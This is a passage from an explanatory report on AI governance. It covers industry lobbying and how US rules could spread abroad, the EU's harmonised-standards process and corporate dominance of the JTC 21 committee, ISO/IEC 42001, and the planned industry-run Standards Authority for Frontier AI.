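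Companies also spend against one another. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Leading the Future, on the other side, raised about six times that amount in 2025. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, overstated a real imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

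Money may have its greatest effect before anyone writes a bill, and comparing drafts can't detect that effect. A candidate who saw what Leading the Future did to Bores might avoid the subject of AI regulation. A company with dozens of lobbyists can explain its position to every office in Congress, while a small charity can visit only a few.

### How American terms travel abroad

These disputes matter to people outside the United States because a company can take the terms it accepts at home and propose them to other governments. In one small example, within about a year of California's legislators choosing the number 50 for SB 53, OpenAI was using it in the document that also shows its compliance with the EU Code, and Anthropic had put it into its draft for Congress.

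A federal law would give companies a much stronger template. Suppose Congress lets developers pay their own evaluators and allows the government to block a model only when a catastrophe is imminent. A developer could then ask Canada or Japan to accept the same evaluations, on the grounds that it already meets the rules of the country with the most advanced AI companies. OpenAI made a similar request in its letter to Newsom, although it was asking an American state to accept a European code.

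A strict American law could spread to other countries in the same way. If the MONITOR Act passed, American developers would have to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and they would have a reason to want the same rule for their foreign competitors. Bradford described companies that adapted to the EU's laws and then lobbied for stricter laws at home, whereas these developers would be lobbying other countries to match the law at home.

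The EU is less likely to adopt American terms because it already has a law and a regulator. But companies asked for changes to that law soon after it passed, and a weak US federal law would help them argue that Europe's rules put its economy at a disadvantage. Countries that have not yet legislated have less to defend, and their officials may find it more practical to use a finished American text and accept a company's offer of help than to write a law from scratch.

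## Who writes the technical standards

Companies can still influence what an AI law requires after legislators pass it, because laws often leave the technical details to standards bodies. Most of these are private organisations in which experts from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups agree on the text of each standard. The experts do much of this work in confidence.

### How a standard gains legal force

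In the EU, a text becomes a "harmonised standard" in four steps:

1. The European Commission requests it. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that bring together Europe's national standards organisations, for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management and human oversight.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft. For AI this is a joint committee of the two bodies, known as JTC 21.
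3. The national organisations comment on the draft and vote.
4. The Commission checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, the law presumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Makers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance, so they can check a system against the standard themselves and start selling it. An authority can still challenge the product, but it has to show what is wrong with it. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private bodies write them and usually sell copies.

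The 2023 request concerned high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. Frontier developers therefore already have a stake in who writes the standards, although none has yet been written for their models.

### From "acceptable" risk to a clause someone can test

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics it has set in advance. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". Engineers can't test for "acceptable", so a standard has to turn the word into instructions. The table shows two invented clauses that do this for a tool that selects job applicants for interview.

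| Text | What a tester checks | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The Act: remaining risk must be "acceptable" | Nothing specific | Nobody yet |
| Process clause: before testing, the maker must write down the largest gap between groups that it will accept, and give reasons | Whether the document exists and the tool stayed within the limit | The maker |
| Outcome clause: each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate | The selection rates | The committee |

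Suppose the tool selects 30% of men and 25% of women for interviews. The women's rate is 83% of the men's, which is above the 80% threshold in the outcome clause, so the tool passes. But if 10,000 women apply, 500 fewer of them get an interview than if they were selected at the men's rate. By choosing 80%, the committee decided that this gap is acceptable, which is a judgment about discrimination.

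The 80% figure comes from an American guideline, the four-fifths rule. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, cites one expert who said that a tool built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the UK. Disagreements like this are one reason committees prefer process clauses. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" and still sell a harmful system.

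### Who sits on the EU's AI committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attends. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved, or whom others described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people.

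| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the group. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees in the group.

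The 55% is a reasonable estimate, but its margin of error is wide because the count is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the business share could range from 39%, if none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or consultancy, to 68%, if all of them did. Consultants also look for clients on LinkedIn and may be more likely than civil servants to mention the committee there, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in what people report about themselves.

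Headcounts also don't show how the committee takes decisions. National delegations vote on the drafts, but the four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment do not. A company with offices in several countries can join several national organisations. One expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but heads of delegation have some freedom in how they do so.

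The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. Hallensleben, who had already published an unusual progress report on the drafts, agreed in an interview that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups. The European Commission defended the process, calling the industry majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and saying that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle for standards organisations, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against naming participants.

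*EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (Law Society of Ireland, September 2025) reports that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of the standards after Corporate Europe Observatory complained.

None of this shows that companies weakened a particular clause. The draft standards are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what companies asked for, as they could with drafts of the Code of Practice.

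### The state of the EU standards in late 2026

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026. Also in October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public comment. The committee had already approved two documents, on data quality and unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias?* points out that neither is a standard and that the one on bias is based on an international text.

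If the committee finishes the standards around the end of 2026, the Commission will have most of a year to assess and cite them before the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Small companies depend most on that timetable, because large ones can more easily pay lawyers to prove compliance another way.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the international route

When JTC 21 began its work, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) were already writing international AI standards. Their agreements with CEN and CENELEC give priority to international texts that meet European needs. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international texts, and six of the editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft.

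The best-known technical standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI by adopting a policy, deciding who is responsible, assessing risks, auditing itself and correcting the problems it finds. Anthropic is one of the companies that use it. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation does these things. The certificate covers only the organisation's procedures, so a company could hold one and still release a dangerous model.

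According to an expert who worked on both committees, American technology companies pushed for the EU to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The Commission found that it didn't fit the AI Act, partly because ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against lost profit. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected that companies wanted the delay, but offered no proof. The committee eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted and replacing the rest.

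International standards have more influence on countries that lack the EU's expertise. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their product rules on international standards where these exist. Governments can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose, and Roberts and Ziosi note that they often do. But a government that follows the standard is safer from a trade complaint. The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to the AI in an imported medical device, but less clearly to a chatbot on a foreign server.

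A ministry with few AI specialists therefore has a finished text and a legal reason to use it. A company that helped write the text could influence that country's rules without lobbying its government.

### Why formal standards bodies struggle with frontier AI

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards and people who use them, about whether international standards could make large language models fairer. The experts respected the formal standards bodies but described several problems.

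The first is speed. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, during which a frontier developer may release several generations of models. ISO has faster procedures, but they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to shape the result in their own interest. Attempts to include more people have sometimes slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions the others had nearly settled.

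Committees that expect to settle disagreements on technical grounds are also poorly suited to questions of fairness. Older AI tools mostly sorted people or things into categories, so a tester could compare rates, as in the hiring example. A language model writes text for thousands of purposes, and experts have not agreed on what counts as a fair answer across all of them.

Helping to write standards takes a lot of time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some frontier developers were also missing. Interviewees said that OpenAI, for example, was largely absent because it had no tradition of this work and little reason to start. An AI model works without common standards, whereas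 internet companies need them for their networks to connect.

Companies often don't adopt the finished standards. They can choose among similar documents from industry groups and government institutes, and some interviewees felt overwhelmed by how many there are.

Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies handle "trailing-edge" questions, on which good practice is well established, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Faster institutions would handle "leading-edge" questions, such as how to test the newest models. An ISO standard could then require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, while a specialist institute kept the test up to date.

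The proposal fits the evidence on speed, although the interviews covered only fairness. Tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack involve fewer disputes about values, but they go out of date even faster. But a body that can change a test quickly can also change what the standard requires, without the vote or wide consultation needed at ISO, so much depends on who runs it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a public body that could write technical standards. In October 2026, it announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. It does not intend to impose requirements on developers.

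### The developers' own standards bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as frontier safety frameworks. Roberts and Ziosi say these reports often work much like standards in practice. The forum can't compel its members to follow them.

In 2026 three of the founders began planning something stronger. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more detail about the US-led standards body he had asked for in Évian. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted to model it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, and to let it slow the industry if necessary. Within a week, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported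 that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind.

The administration's plan stalled. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised the president against the idea. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

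*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA would set common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide how outside auditors can qualify. A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself, since the US government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this. The planners did not expect SAFA to assess Meta or most developers of open models at first, and some people in the industry feared that it would become a barrier to these competitors.

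The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. SAFA would have no such supervisor, and its founders had not explained how it would enforce its standards. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Graham Steele (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, draws a similar lesson from financial regulation. He accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a replacement for public oversight.

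SAFA's target date had not passed by early December, and the firmest deadlines that month came from the White House. The six companies that had signed its September accord, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. If each company writes its own standards, their auditors could approve very different levels of safety, which gives SAFA an opening to supply a common standard.

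Congress could still have the government write the technical standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards that the government sets, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Even then, officials would probably start by looking at whatever standards the industry already used.

### The advantage of arriving early

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied global standard-setting in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), partly by surveying companies. They found that the companies that gained most had good organisation behind them at home and took part early, because a draft is much easier to change before others have agreed to it. European companies often did better than American ones. Each European country had one main standards organisation, which told its members about new projects early and presented a single position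 on their behalf, while hundreds of American bodies competed with one another.

In AI, some American companies share the European advantage. Microsoft, through its European offices, works inside the national organisations that Büthe and Mattli thought gave European companies their lead. It also got involved early at ISO, where its employees edited texts that JTC 21 later used as a starting point. But the dispute over 42001 shows a limit to this advantage. Microsoft and others contributed heavily to the first draft, and European experts still rejected the parts that conflicted with the AI Act, which they could do because they had a detailed law to compare the draft with. A country without an AI law would have had much less reason to object.

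OpenAI got involved in the newer standards bodies early, but was late to join the formal ones. If SAFA publishes the first detailed rules for testing frontier models, the British institute, ISO and eventually JTC 21 may all start from its text. Governments in the global South have a vote at ISO, although Roberts and Ziosi heard that they often abstain because they can't follow the work closely enough. They have no vote in the Frontier Model Forum, and the plans for SAFA don't include one for them.
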